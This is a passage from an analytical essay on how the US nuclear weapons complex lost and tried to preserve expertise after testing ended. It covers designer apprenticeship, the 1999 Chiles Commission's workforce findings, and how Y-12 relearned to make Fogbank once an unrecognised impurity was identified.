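The work on ageing is good evidence that the laboratories kept learning, but weaker evidence that the older designers' judgment survived. An inspector may become very good at finding cracks without knowing whether a crack would affect the explosion. Designers who had conducted nuclear tests used to answer that question.

### Learning from people who had tested

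Two anthropologists observed the laboratories as they adapted to the end of testing. Hugh Gusterson studied Livermore, and his 1996 book on the laboratory became a model for later work of this kind. One designer told him that perhaps one in twenty proposed ideas reached the test schedule, and that he had seen men in tears over how their proposals were received. The senior designers' review was therefore harsh as well as instructive, and a newcomer who got through it still faced the test itself.

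About a decade after the last test, Gusterson (2005) described the scientists who had stayed as regrouping around simulated testing and trying to train a new generation to maintain devices it could not test. The work had shrunk in some respects, though even choosing a new epoxy for an ageing weapon could frighten a design team unsure whether the weapon would still work. It was harder in other respects because the scientists had to devise laboratory experiments to help them understand ageing weapons, convert old two-dimensional codes, and use modern physics to interpret test data that had sat in filing cabinets since the 1950s and 1960s.

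McNamara went to Los Alamos in 1997 as a doctoral student and spent six years there. She had meant to study how the laboratory talked about diversity, but the staff kept joking that an anthropologist had come to the right place because they were relics or dinosaurs. One senior engineer, whose office was full of souvenirs from twenty years of tests, asked her how to save a dying culture. He doubted that younger staff who had never worked at the Nevada site could carry out a test if asked.

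McNamara argued that the cycle of designing and testing weapons also produced experts. Each round took between six months and five years, and the rounds overlapped, so newcomers could always join a test in preparation. They worked beside experienced people and gradually took on more responsibility and more risk of failure. Each test also let older staff show that they were still competent. When the cycle stopped, the laboratory lost its usual ways of training staff and assessing their skill.

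The designers' own job changed too. One told her that they were now "assessors" rather than designers, and that some of his colleagues disliked the idea. A senior designer, to whom she gave the pseudonym Robert, said that they now analysed defects and judged whether they mattered. Livermore's designers had done much the same with their scratched parts in the 1980s, but as a chore alongside design work, whereas now it was most of the job.

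Veterans still taught new designers. In 1999 McNamara sat in on classes of TITANS, a Los Alamos course where they mixed technical lessons with stories about embarrassing failures and brilliantly solved problems. One student had spent a summer at the laboratory while finishing a doctorate in high-energy physics, doing simple calculations on paper for a mentor, and had returned to a permanent job modelling explosions. He worked closely with two of the most respected senior designers, who talked to him about the days of testing and the role of intuition in writing codes. He told McNamara that he was learning a lore about how people did things and how they did not.

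This looks much like the apprenticeship that MacKenzie and Spinardi had described, and it had continued for seven years after testing ended. The student's teachers had formed their judgment during tests in Nevada and could correct him from experience. But anyone he trains later will learn from someone who never saw a prediction fail in a full test. The uninvention argument depends on what happens at that next step, which fieldwork in the late 1990s came too early to observe.

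The two anthropologists also found different moods. Several of Gusterson's interviewees at Livermore thought stewardship was boring, and one compared it to polishing excrement. McNamara found hardly any such boredom among the designers she knew at Los Alamos, young or old. The difference may have been due to the laboratories or the years, and bored people were perhaps less likely to sign up for a two-year course. McNamara emphasized the purpose of the work. She thought that newcomers who believed the country needed a nuclear deterrent would engage with the old problems and find new ways to solve them. She thought this commitment protected knowledge better than any archive, but added that it was not sufficient.

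Almost fifteen years into the moratorium, McNamara considered the weapons programmes "remarkably healthy" on the whole. Many of the most experienced people had left, yet nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the deterrent. But that credibility reflects other people's trust in the laboratories, and people can go on trusting them after the skill is lost, particularly if the skill is secret and nobody sees it fail.

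### Who certifies the experts?

Robert told McNamara that weapons design never acquired an equivalent of the bar exam or medical boards, because everyone understood that nuclear tests served as the exam for the people who mattered. After testing ended, experts from the laboratories and the government met once a year to certify that the weapons would work. He called this a "paper exercise" that left open the main question of who certified the experts and who would certify their replacements.

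The laboratories did not repeat a test enough times to provide statistical evidence, because tests cost too much and there was always another weapon to develop. The armed forces trusted the laboratories largely because the same group of people had successfully designed and fired many different devices. Still, a test could show that a respected designer was wrong, in front of colleagues and on a known day. Since 1992 the laboratories have had several partial substitutes for this check on designers' judgment.

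The old test results are the most obvious check on a new designer's judgment. A supervisor could ask the designer to predict the outcome of a past test without looking it up. A large error would be informative, but a correct prediction would be less so because the code's builders had probably used that test, or others like it, to adjust the code. The records also need interpreting. McNamara spent an afternoon with a retired scientist who was annotating data from a 1980s test. The scientist explained that many things could have affected the quality of the data, and that a person without test experience might not know to allow for them. "This is all in my head," he said. If he was right, the archive becomes a less reliable check as the people who made it die.

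Experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion provide new evidence and can catch mistakes. But as McNamara points out, the nuclear parts of a warhead work as a whole, whereas engineers can take out most of the other parts and test them separately. Review by experienced colleagues is a good check on a young designer while such colleagues are available.

From about 2000 the laboratories developed a more formal approach called QMU. Its users try to state how much margin a weapon has against failure and how uncertain they are about each factor that could reduce it. Livermore described QMU as a better way of certifying the stockpile than testing, because it forces people to look for gaps in their own understanding. The method helps by putting the designers' doubts on paper, where others can argue with them. It works less well for problems nobody has thought of. Collins's baker, for example,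 would not have listed the warm pipe among her uncertainties. The laboratories try to allow for such unknowns, but someone still has to decide how large the allowance should be.

Another option is to build weapons that require less judgment. In 2006 Congress was funding studies of a Reliable Replacement Warhead with wide margins against failure. NNSA described the idea as designing warheads it could certify, instead of having to certify those it had already built. Supporters expected that the new warhead could be certified without a nuclear test. Wide margins would ease the problem of the cliff, but people would first have to judge whether the margins were wide enough, using codes that nobody could check against a test of that design.

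Some critics of the laboratories doubt that stewardship needs full design and test skills. A modest amount of expertise might be enough if the plants replaced worn parts with nearly identical ones. This is a serious objection to the more alarming versions of the argument, but it depends on the plants being able to make such parts and on someone being able to judge when a part is close enough. Lost skills show up sooner at the plants than among the designers, because an inspection can reveal a bad part without a nuclear test.

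No weapon is known to have failed because an inexperienced designer approved it, and no full test has confirmed the new generation's predictions, so neither the fear that judgment is being lost nor McNamara's more hopeful view has been proved. Judgment does seem more likely to survive with the mentoring and sense of purpose that she documented than without them. The laboratories have had an interest in both views. In the 1980s they wanted the public to believe that skill would fade without testing, and under stewardship they needed the government to believe that it had not. McNamara did her research inside Los Alamos, and her 2006 paper is a Sandia report. Her position gave her access that outsiders seldom get, but it is also a reason to want evidence from outside the laboratories.

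### Forgetting as a policy

McNamara notes that supporters of a test ban had argued since the 1950s that it would slow the arms race by limiting its signatories' ability to develop new weapons. Opponents answered that confidence in the deterrent depended on expertise that testing maintained. Both sides more or less agreed that skill depends on testing, but they disagreed about whether losing that skill would be good.

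Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, is among those who would welcome the loss. He argues that nuclear disarmament could be made hard to reverse through the "unmaking" of the whole weapons complex, which he treats as a large system of people, institutions and equipment. This would involve the erosion of tacit knowledge, the breakup of the network of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions that holds the complex together, a change in how people talk about nuclear weapons, and new arrangements for governing the process. On this view, leaving a retired designer's post unfilled is a small step towards a safer world, though the managers of a weapons laboratory would want to fill it.

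A policy of forgetting faces the reverse of Robert's problem, because a disarmed government would want its rivals to believe that it could not quickly rebuild. Inspectors could confirm that it had demolished a plant or accounted for its plutonium, but they could not easily confirm that a few dozen former designers had lost their judgment, or that none of them had taught anyone. A rival that feared deception would probably assume that the skill was still there. Civil nuclear industries would also keep training people in some of the relevant work. Ritchie's list is more convincing because it includes institutions and materials, which inspectors can check, so nobody has to rely on forgetting alone.

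## The Chiles Commission's warning of 1999

In the early 1990s the United States was dismantling nuclear warheads while many of the people who had designed them were retiring. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent body that Congress had set up to advise the Energy Department, warned the department about this in December 1993, a little over a year after the last U.S. nuclear test. Its *Recommendation 93-6 to the Secretary of Energy* (1993) dealt with two jobs in which missing knowledge could cause an accident: dismantling weapons at Pantex, and conducting a test in Nevada if the president ever ordered another.

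Pantex already had much documentation on the weapons, but the board believed that the original designers knew things nobody had recorded, such as why a weapon had a particular feature and what problems had come up in production or in the stockpile. Many of these designers were about to leave. The University of California, which ran Los Alamos and Livermore, had offered its staff an incentive to retire, and other contractors were planning layoffs. Recent moves to discourage hiring retired staff as consultants made it harder to recover their knowledge later.

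The board expected experienced people to leave and those who stayed to become less competent at testing, a highly skilled operation that nobody was performing. Safety at the Nevada site had always depended heavily on rules and procedures, which take long experience to apply well. The board therefore proposed preserving the skill through exercises that would rehearse a test up to placing the device in the ground. It also asked the department to consider built-in safety devices that would reduce the need for experienced staff, though such devices can protect only against accidents that engineers have foreseen.

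The Department of Energy's *Implementation Plan for DNFSB Recommendation 93-6* (1994) called for the department to list critical skills, find the people who had them, and record what they knew, starting with those who had left or were about to leave. Where possible, the experts would pass on their knowledge by taking part in dismantlement work. Otherwise, staff would interview them as part of their exit paperwork. At Y-12, the uranium plant, the goal was to preserve skills in assembly and disassembly. This suited the board's concern with safe dismantlement, but it gave interviewers no particular reason to ask how the plant had made a material it no longer produced.

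In March 1996 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1996) accepted a revised plan but complained that the long delay had made the original problem worse. The department asked to close the matter that December, and John Conway, the board's chairman, refused. Conway (1997) agreed that the department had handed over every document it had promised, but interviews with the experts on several weapons were still unfinished.

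Energy Secretary Bill Richardson proposed closure again on 2 April 1999 and promised that the department would keep discussing the preservation of knowledge with the board (Richardson, 1999). Conway (1999) accepted later that month, noting that a new report by a congressional commission had confirmed a significant loss of experience through retirement. The dispute later revived, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (2005) acknowledged in a reply the board's concern that the department was not supporting its earlier commitments.

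### How the commission gathered its evidence

The warning came from the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), usually called the Chiles Commission after its chairman, the retired admiral Henry Chiles. Congress had created it in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1997 to draw up a plan for recruiting and keeping the scientists, engineers and technicians needed to maintain a safe and reliable stockpile without underground tests. Congress did not ask it whether the stockpile needed so much expertise, which some critics of the laboratories doubted.

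The eight commissioners included physicists from Stanford and MIT, a retired Air Force general, a lawyer and a university president. Two had ties to Livermore, one as a current assistant to its director and the other as a former head of its nuclear design work. Their knowledge was useful to the commission, but Livermore stood to gain from a finding that it should hire more people.

During 1998 the commissioners visited all eight sites of the weapons complex. They held about 75 focus groups with over 1,000 staff and met at least 100 people one to one. They also compared the complex with outside employers such as Lockheed Martin and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and talked to students and teachers at universities where the complex had traditionally recruited. They sent a questionnaire of more than a hundred questions to about 10,700 contractor and federal employees. It was voluntary and anonymous,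 and 5,733 people completed it.

A response rate of 53 per cent is respectable for a long voluntary survey. The commission called the results unbiased because the people who replied matched the workforce at each site in job, age and education. Matching on those traits does not rule out bias, since workers with a grievance may be more or less likely to reply than otherwise similar colleagues. The response rate also varied widely by site, and at Y-12 only 353 of 1,648 people replied.

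| Site | Survey response | Change in total employment, 1993–98 | Staff rating of career stability, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 72% | −7% | 4.9 |
| Livermore | 51% | −16% | 4.9 |
| Sandia | 50% | −12% | 4.7 |
| Kansas City | 58% | −29% | 2.5 |
| Pantex | 73% | −6% | 3.4 |
| Y-12 | 21% | −36% | 2.9 |
| Savannah River | 35% | −35% | 4.3 |
| Nevada test site | 49% | −59% | 3.9 |

Staff at every site surveyed valued interesting work, pay, benefits, job security and respectful treatment most, and those at Kansas City and Y-12 thought they had much less job security than they wanted. Only 44 per cent of staff under 30 intended to stay in nuclear weapons work until they retired, compared with 84 per cent of those over 50. Part of that gap is inevitable, since staying until retirement means forty more years for a 25-year-old but only ten for a 55-year-old. A survey is a reasonable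 way to learn about morale, but this one went only to current staff, and people who had already left might have explained their decision better than anyone.

The survey is much weaker evidence about skill. The commission asked whether anyone else in the organisation could do the respondent's work during a long sabbatical, and 35 per cent said no, including 43 per cent at the Nevada site. These answers could mean that each person had a rare skill, that the office was short of staff, or that people like to think they are indispensable. Seventy per cent said that their job let them use and maintain their technical skills, but people who have never had to test their judgment may not know that it has weakened. No questionnaire could have found a dependence that nobody had recognised.

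### How downsizing removed both teachers and learners

The personnel records are better evidence. Total employment at the eight sites had fallen by about 23 per cent since 1993, but this figure includes people working on environmental clean-up and civilian research. Employment in the weapons programme alone fell by 43 per cent between 1993 and 1998, partly because the government ended weapons work at other plants and moved some staff to different jobs. By 1998 about 17,000 of the 47,000 people at the eight sites worked on weapons.

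With no new warheads to build, the complex could reasonably employ fewer people, but the commission was more concerned about the age of those who remained. Over 34 per cent of the weapons workforce was above 50, compared with just over 20 per cent of scientists and engineers employed nationwide. The comparison is rough, as the commission partly conceded, because weapons staff could be expected to be somewhat older than average. Still, the average age had risen from 43 to 48 in nine years at Y-12 and from 44 to 47 in eight years at Livermore, faster than it would have if younger people had replaced those who left.

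According to the main text of the commission's report, more than 60 per cent of the nuclear designers at Los Alamos and Livermore were between 50 and 65. An appendix, however, lists 56 weapons designers at Livermore, of whom only 22, or 39 per cent, were above 50. Both figures can be right only if the designers at Los Alamos were much older, or if the commission counted a narrower group in one place than in the other. The appendix figures are still worrying, because Livermore had only three designers under 35. The commission found wide agreement that a new designer needed five or more years beside senior colleagues before working independently, which is close to what MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees had said.

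The complex's workforce had aged because managers shrank it in the usual ways, by stopping most hiring and offering older workers money to retire early. These methods cut the payroll quickly and are kinder than dismissals. But where newcomers learn mainly by working beside veterans, the methods remove both the teachers and the learners. The people in between, mostly aged 40 to 60, can keep the work going for years, so managers see little sign of trouble in output. Productivity may even improve for a while, because nobody is spending time on training. The work suffers when the middle group starts to retire and there is nobody to replace them.

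Between 1993 and 1996 the weapons divisions at Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers and lost more than 400. Even so, the laboratory's weapons workforce was 13.5 per cent larger in 1998 than in 1993, at least partly because it had taken on production work. A laboratory with money could therefore restore its staff numbers fairly fast, but restoring experience would take longer if each new designer needed five years with a teacher.

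Y-12 was the most extreme case. Over the same four years its weapons programme hired 60 people and lost over 1,200. Its managers told the commission that 75 per cent of the remaining workforce could already retire. More than half of the machinists were over 50 and none was under 35, and their trade took several years of informal apprenticeship to learn. About a thousand of the plant's 4,000 weapons staff worked in obsolete buildings in poor to fair condition, which probably made it harder to attract younger people.

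The commission asked managers at each site to name the areas in which they worried about having so few skilled workers. They named 43 of these "fragile" skills, including ten each at Kansas City and the Nevada site and five at Y-12. Managers at the Savannah River tritium operation named none. The list is useful but depends on each manager's judgment of what counts as fragile. The commission also counted about 9,000 "weapons specialists", people whose knowledge came only from long experience on the job. This count is less reliable because the sites used different methods. The plants and the Nevada site picked out roughly 2,000 such people, while the laboratory directors counted everyone in their weapons programmes.

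The commission made a simple projection of how much hiring this called for, assuming that everyone over 50 would retire within 12 years, that younger staff would go on resigning at the current rate, and that the workforce would stay the same size. On these assumptions the complex needed about 1,200 new people a year, some 350 of them at the laboratories. By 1998 Los Alamos and Livermore were hiring at roughly the right pace, but all the production plants were well below it. The assumption of a constant workforce is the doubtful one, because several plants were still shrinking. Savannah River's future tritium work was fairly clear, but the other plants struggled to estimate their staffing needs because the department had not finished its plan for refurbishing the warheads. Even a plant with too many workers could have too few young ones, but a manager under orders to cut staff would have found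 it hard to argue for hiring apprentices.

The nuclear weapons complex needed only about 500 new specialists a year, while over 140,000 US citizens and permanent residents earned degrees in relevant fields. Recruiters did face a booming job market, and many students had never heard of the laboratories and plants. But even the graduates they hired still had to learn the science and craft of nuclear weapons, which universities do not teach. Slow security clearances reduced the time available for this. New recruits often spent long periods on unclassified work unrelated to their jobs while they waited for clearance and their future teachers moved closer to retirement.

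### Archives, apprentices and rarely used techniques

The commission's ninth finding separated two tasks that officials tended to lump together as "knowledge transfer". The first was archiving, which had to be done before the people who had done the original work left. The complex had to preserve the data behind each type of weapon, establish how each weapon performed, and record specifications for every component that a plant might someday have to make again. The commission found this work under way but could not tell whether it had enough money, staff or priority to succeed.

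The second was training, which the complex had always done mainly through mentoring and practice on the job. Formal courses were new and small. Los Alamos had begun its TITANS course for designers in 1996, and Sandia had started a two-year intern programme with twelve people in October 1998. Nobody had yet assessed either curriculum or decided how to measure success. Survey respondents rated on-the-job training as the most effective way to improve their daily work. They rated mentoring as ineffective at Pantex and Y-12 and slightly better than average at the laboratories and Kansas City, but the term meant such different things at different sites that the commission drew no conclusion.

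Archiving and training preserve different kinds of knowledge. A specification describes what a part should be like but, as the British veterans of Los Alamos had found, not necessarily how to make it. An apprentice learns how to make the part but may never learn why the designer wanted it that way. In the 1990s both tasks fell to the same senior engineers on top of their ordinary work, so annotating old records left them less time to train anyone. The commission doubted that the complex had enough experienced staff, or that they had enough time, to train newcomers once hiring picked up.

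It also found that the end of testing and new production had affected each kind of worker differently. Designers had lost nuclear tests as the final check on their skill. Engineers could still test most of what they worked on, but they no longer designed whole new systems. Technicians in a refurbishment programme may need some techniques only at long intervals, because parts of a warhead wear out at very different rates. A technician might learn a technique, use it for a few months and not need it again for many years. By then he may have retired, and the plant has to start again from the written procedure.

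The commission recommended training each technician in several jobs. This would help a plant schedule its work, make its staff more employable, and keep a rare technique from depending on a single person. But a technician trained in five jobs has less time to practise each one, and if a plant does not use a process for fifteen years, everyone trained in it will be out of practice.

The tenth finding concerned reconstitution, or restoring a capability after the people, plant or practice behind it have gone. The Energy Department was supposed to be ready to resume testing and build new weapons if the president required it, but it had no systematic plan for bringing back the skilled people who had left. Some sites called on their retirees. However, the commission found no plan for recalling people who had moved from the weapons programme to other jobs, even at the same site. Nobody kept them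 informed about the work they had left, so their knowledge was going out of date.

### A reserve of former workers

Four of the commission's twelve recommendations dealt directly with personnel. One called for a long-term plan, for each site and for the whole complex, to replace workers with critical skills before they retired. Another called for letting contractors set competitive pay without asking the department to approve individual cases. The other two covered training and the use of former employees. The commission also wanted the department to complete its long-term schedule of warhead refurbishment so that each plant would know its workload. This was equally important for the plants, because a manager cannot hire apprentices for work that may never arrive.

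The commission proposed that review by experienced colleagues take over the role that nuclear tests had played for designers. The reviewers should come from both design laboratories, have test experience and not be involved in the work under review. Retirees might be especially valuable, but many of the people with test experience were already near retirement or past it. The commission also wanted periodic checks on whether the complex still had the skills to conduct a nuclear test, with exercises for the skills that ordinary work did not use.

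The commission also looked for real projects that would keep engineers in practice, and cited a joint programme with the Navy that involved almost every step of designing a warhead system and fitting its parts together. A separate panel that Congress had set up to assess the stockpile soon made a similar case. In *FY 1999 Report*, Agnew, Foster and colleagues (1999) wanted the stewardship programme to be able to design replacement weapons, both as insurance and to train new staff. They also called archiving urgent because the workforce was ageing. Their agreement with the commission was not fully independent, since General Larry Welch, one of the commissioners, was a senior adviser to the panel, and David Graham worked on the staff of both.

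The commission's most original proposal was a Nuclear Weapons Workers Reserve, modelled on the military reserves. Its members would be people with key skills who had left the weapons programme for other work. They would keep their security clearances and return for a week or two each year, and the government would pay them for that time and for staying available. The reserve would be small and would cover only jobs that took years to learn, because the complex could hire newcomers when needed for jobs they could learn in a few months.

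The commission insisted that reservists do real work beside current employees, using the skills they were supposed to retain. It was right, but this condition limits what a reserve can do. A former designer could come back each year and review a current problem. Someone who had run a production line that the plant had since shut down would have no line to return to. The reserve would still keep that person identified, cleared and available to consult, which could save a good deal of searching later. But the person's skill would go unpracticed unless the plant ran the process from time to time, and the commission did not propose running idle processes only for this purpose.

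Under the plan, retirees would also train recruits, since the remaining staff were too busy, and help with the archives. The commission reported a complaint from current employees that retired experts tended to do the work themselves instead of letting others learn it. It also suggested asking former engineers to explain past design decisions, especially where the original material or manufacturing method was no longer available. This suggestion probably comes closest to the later trouble with Fogbank, although it concerned why designers had chosen a material, not how a plant had made it.

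### "Not in crisis"

The commission nevertheless concluded that the programme was "not in crisis, but additional steps are needed now". It found healthy signs in the complex, including stable funding, a dedicated workforce, and hiring and training that were starting again. It warned of a crisis of talent within 15 years if hiring did not speed up, but thought there was still time because most of the experienced staff had not yet left. Later accounts that treat the report as an announcement of disaster leave out its finding that the programme was not in crisis.

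The report predicted trouble with particular materials only where production had already stopped for well-known reasons. It named only two production capabilities to restore, those for plutonium parts and tritium, and the department was already working on both. It also warned generally that old weapons were likely to contain materials that were no longer available or that manufacturers now made differently. The word Fogbank does not appear in the report, but this does not prove that the commissioners had never heard of the material, because a public report on secret work might have had to omit it. They had reason to think about the W76, the warhead concerned, since the documents they collected included a March 1998 study on extending its life.

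Y-12, the commission's most extreme case of lost staff, later had to relearn how to make Fogbank. From its figures on ages and departures, the commission could tell which plant was most exposed but not which process would fail. To find that out, someone would have had to try the old production steps one by one.

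## How the making of Fogbank was forgotten and relearned

Very little about Fogbank is public. NNSA issued a page of questions and answers in August 2009, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces in full. The agency confirmed that some weapons in the US stockpile contain Fogbank and that it was using the material to refurbish the W76, but declined to say what the material is or does. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes Dennis Ruddy, who once ran Y-12 for the government's contractor, as saying that the material, its composition, its use in the weapon and the process for making it are all classified. Outside analysts have published guesses about some of this, but the history of how Y-12 lost and recovered the process can be understood without them.

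### How Y-12 lost the process

Published accounts differ on when production ended. GAO placed the manufacture of Fogbank in the 1980s and the closure of its facilities in the 1990s. The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, a May 2009 magazine essay drawing on unclassified official sources, dates production from 1975 to 1989. It adds that the building then lay dormant and that the government had scheduled it for decommissioning by 1993. NNSA dated the decision to end production and dismantle the plant to the early 1990s, after production of a later warhead, the W88, ended. These dates may refer to different events, with the last batch made in 1989 and the formal decision to close the plant a few years later.

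If so, the plant stood idle but intact for a time, while many of its operators were probably still at Y-12. That would have been the cheapest time to write down what they did, or to run a few more batches while somebody took notes. But nobody was yet planning to refurbish the W76, as NNSA later pointed out in its own defence, and a manager with a shrinking budget had little reason to pay to record a process that no programme needed.

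By 2000, little of the knowledge or equipment for making Fogbank remained. GAO found that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone with expertise in it had retired or left. Y-12 had dismantled the production facilities except for a pilot plant, a few machines that had made small quantities for tests.

NNSA objected to the suggestion that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. It said that it had not lost the recipe and that any new production line for a complex material runs into trouble. It conceded that the retirement of the people who had built the original line made the job harder. A spokesman, Damien LaVera, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* that the department had not lost its crucial skills, but that keeping experienced scientists and training new ones was "an ongoing concern".

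The denial is partly consistent with the auditors' account, because some sort of recipe must have survived for engineers to reconstruct the process from historical records. It is harder to reconcile with an article on the episode by NNSA's own laboratory at Los Alamos, titled *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*. According to the passages TWZ quotes from it, most of the people involved in the original production "were no longer available".

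### The recovery, 2000 to 2008

In 2000 NNSA chose a life extension programme to keep the W76 in service until at least 2040. From the start it ranked the manufacture of Fogbank among the programme's highest risks, so it knew that it lacked the records, the people and the plant.

NNSA considered a substitute material that would be cheaper and easier to make, but it had three reasons to prefer Fogbank. Los Alamos's computer models were not yet good enough to show that the substitute would behave exactly as Fogbank did. The Navy, which would receive the warheads, strongly preferred Fogbank because of its record in nuclear tests. NNSA was also confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. Yet GAO noted that NNSA's own review of the earlier W87 warhead refurbishment had listed "we did it before so we can do it again" among assumptions that are often wrong.

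NNSA judged that two years of trial production would be enough to relearn the process, and it wanted a new plant running at Y-12 by March 2005. Until then, engineers would practise on the pilot line. They worked there from 2000 to 2003, stopped when NNSA moved the money to other warheads, and got new funds in 2004. They found during the pilot work that certain techniques greatly affected the product's quality, and they adjusted the process accordingly. The old operators may well have known about these techniques without anyone recording them.

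The new plant could not be an exact copy of the old one, because it had to meet modern health and safety requirements. It was also the first manufacturing facility Y-12 had built in thirty years, so Y-12 was out of practice at building plants as well as making Fogbank. The plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for trial production.

In March 2007 NNSA found that the final batches had problems and that it could not produce usable Fogbank. It launched an emergency effort, "Code Blue", which made the material a priority for the design laboratories and the production plants, hoping still to finish the first refurbished warhead that September. The effort failed, and NNSA delayed the date by a year. It also again considered a substitute, because computer models had improved. The Washington Examiner essay dates the start of Code Blue to September 2007. GAO's order of events is more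 plausible, because an effort to meet a September deadline must have started earlier.

NNSA later said it had been making Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008. The first public sign came that August. In *W76 LEP Back on Track*, Lewis (2008) reproduced a reporter's account of a visit to Y-12, where workers had just completed the first set of refurbished W76 parts. Ted Sherry, the federal manager of the site, told the reporter that a technical issue had required help from other sites and involved the "reconstitution of an old process". Bill Ostendorff, NNSA's principal deputy administrator, said nobody should underestimate how hard it is to resume a production process many years after stopping it.

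Neither man named the material. Lewis, an arms control specialist, said that officials had talked readily about Fogbank when they thought it might bring in money for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which they had presented as a way to avoid troublesome old materials. His suspicion is reasonable, and it applies to much of the public record on Fogbank. Officials had a motive to stress the difficulty of making it in 2007, when they were asking for a new warhead, and to play that difficulty down in 2009, after the auditors had criticised them.

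NNSA completed the first refurbished warhead in September 2008. The date of delivery to the Navy is less certain. The Washington Examiner essay gives 17 February 2009, and Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts* also reports a delivery that month, citing an NNSA press release. But in May a Navy spokesman said the service had not received any refurbished weapons. The February event may have been a formal acceptance, with shipment to follow.

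The plant opened late, but engineers then produced usable Fogbank in roughly two years, about as long as NNSA had allowed. For much of the second year, though, they had help from laboratories, other plants and private companies, so the estimate may have been about right only for a larger effort than NNSA had in mind.

### An impurity that nobody had noticed

The public explanation of the bad batches comes from the Los Alamos article in the laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* (issue 2, 2009). According to TWZ's summary, the new plant and reconstructed process made a purer Fogbank than before, and the purer material did not work as intended.

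The difference arose early in the process, when workers cleaned one of Fogbank's ingredients. The modern cleaning method was more thorough than the old one, and it removed a residue that had been the source of an impurity in the product. A later stage of production depended on the impurity's effect. The original makers had not known this. As far as they knew, the impurity was harmless, so they had never specified how much there should be, tested for it or controlled it. Once engineers understood its role, they worked out how much the product needed, added that amount in a separate step and monitored it.

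The process had depended on the impurity without anyone recognising it, much as the baker in Collins's example depended on the warm pipe. The case of Y-12's engineers is more awkward than the baker's because they had improved the recipe in a way that any competent chemist would have approved. Nobody at the old plant could have been expected to write down that the ingredient must stay slightly impure, and a reader who found a crude cleaning method in the records would naturally have assumed that nothing better was available at the time.

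The title *Lost Knowledge Regained* is slightly misleading. Y-12 had lost a working practice that included the right amount of impurity, but no one had known that the impurity mattered until the engineers learned it after 2000.

One possible clue was that the new team's production failures resembled some that the original scientists had noted. This suggests, but does not prove, that the old line had occasionally made material with too little of the impurity, and that its operators had solved the problem without finding the cause. A record of when those failures happened and which batches of the ingredient were involved might have helped a later investigator trace the problem to the ingredient. This is another reason to record failed attempts, as Collins had proposed.

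The finding also complicates the Navy's reason for preferring Fogbank. The nuclear tests had used the material that Y-12 actually made, impurity included. A purer product with the same name and ingredients would have been, in a small way, a substitute, without anyone knowing it. Fortunately, the dependence on the impurity became apparent during production, when the plant could see that the batches were bad. If the material had looked normal at every inspection without the impurity and behaved differently only in the explosion, the engineers would have had no bad batch to investigate and, since 1992, no nuclear test that could have revealed the problem.

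This account warrants some caution because it is short, necessarily leaves out the chemistry, and comes from one of the laboratories responsible for the warhead. It also largely excuses everyone involved, since people cannot be blamed for forgetting something they never knew. But the explanation is specific enough to have been tested in practice. If the impurity were irrelevant, adding it deliberately should have made no difference to the product, and a plant under pressure to deliver would have had no reason to keep the extra step. NNSA went on to deliver refurbished W76s until 2018. However, outsiders cannot check any of the measurements and may never be able to.

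### What records and retired staff could have supplied

People usually tell the Fogbank story as one of forgetting. The Washington Examiner essay compares it to the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the moon, and quotes the aerospace consultant Rand Simberg, who said that most of those who did that work were in their dotage or dead and that much of it had been "more art than science". A column that Microsoft (2016) published for programmers uses Fogbank to illustrate how a software project's background knowledge begins to fade as soon as the team disperses. It adds that even a large investment in documentation can't capture everything.

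Simberg's remark describes tacit knowledge, and Y-12 did lose some of that. The techniques that engineers worked out on the pilot line are the most likely example. The people who had run the old plant presumably also knew how its equipment behaved, which batches to worry about and what to try when one went wrong. They took this knowledge with them when they left, and calling them back in 2000 could have saved some of the time spent on the pilot line. The public sources don't give enough detail to say how much time, or how much of the delay came from lost skills rather than the missing impurity.

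The impurity doesn't fit the description of tacit know-how, because it wasn't part of any worker's skill. If NNSA had traced every former operator in 2000 and interviewed each of them for a week about what mattered most in making Fogbank, none of them would have mentioned it. They could have described how they cleaned the ingredient, but only if the interviewer thought to ask about a step that seemed routine to both of them. The Energy Department's exit interviews in the 1990s would have had the same problem, even if they had covered Fogbank. So would the reserve of former workers that the Chiles Commission proposed, if its members only answered questions.

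Retired operators working in the new plant might have done better. One of them could have seen the modern cleaning equipment and said that they had never done the cleaning that way. Even without knowing why it mattered, he would have given the engineers a difference to investigate. A visiting Canadian made a similar observation at one of the laser laboratories Collins studied. This is the best argument for bringing old staff back to the shop floor, but the approach depends on luck. A new plant differs from an old one in hundreds of ways, and a veteran who objected to all of them would soon be ignored.

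A complete description of the old process, followed exactly, would have reproduced the impurity even if nobody understood it. But the description would have had to include the cleaning method and the quality of the ingredient as it arrived, and the new team would have had to copy both exactly, which modern health and safety rules may not have allowed. When engineers have to change something, they need to know which details are safe to change, and they can't learn that from a list of instructions. Samples of the old ingredient and the old product could have helped more, because a sample retains properties that nobody thought to record, and chemists can compare it with a new batch years later.

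Keeping the line at Y-12 running would have preserved the impurity for as long as the cleaning method stayed the same. Plants often change their methods and suppliers, though, and a safety officer or chemist would probably have introduced better cleaning at the old plant eventually, spoiling the batches there too. But the operators could then have compared the bad batches with good ones from the previous month, with only a few changes to check, and gone back to the old method while they looked for the cause.

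Restarting a process changes nearly everything at once. The Fogbank engineers had a new building, new equipment, new staff and a reconstructed process, so a bad batch could have had many causes, including their own inexperience. Inexperience is especially easy to blame because everyone expects a new team to make mistakes. The team may fail many times before it concludes that it is doing everything right and that the instructions are incomplete. Keeping a process in use gives operators practice, and it also makes a hidden condition much easier to find when it is disturbed, because fewer other things are changing.

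The same problem could arise with other dormant processes. TWZ reported that in March 2020 Allison Bawden, a director at GAO, reminded Congress of the Fogbank delay when she described NNSA's need for newly made explosives, some of which it had not produced at scale since 1993. Nobody can list in advance the unrecognised factors such a process depends on, but a plant can run trial batches early, copy the old method as closely as the rules permit, and then introduce improvements one at a time.

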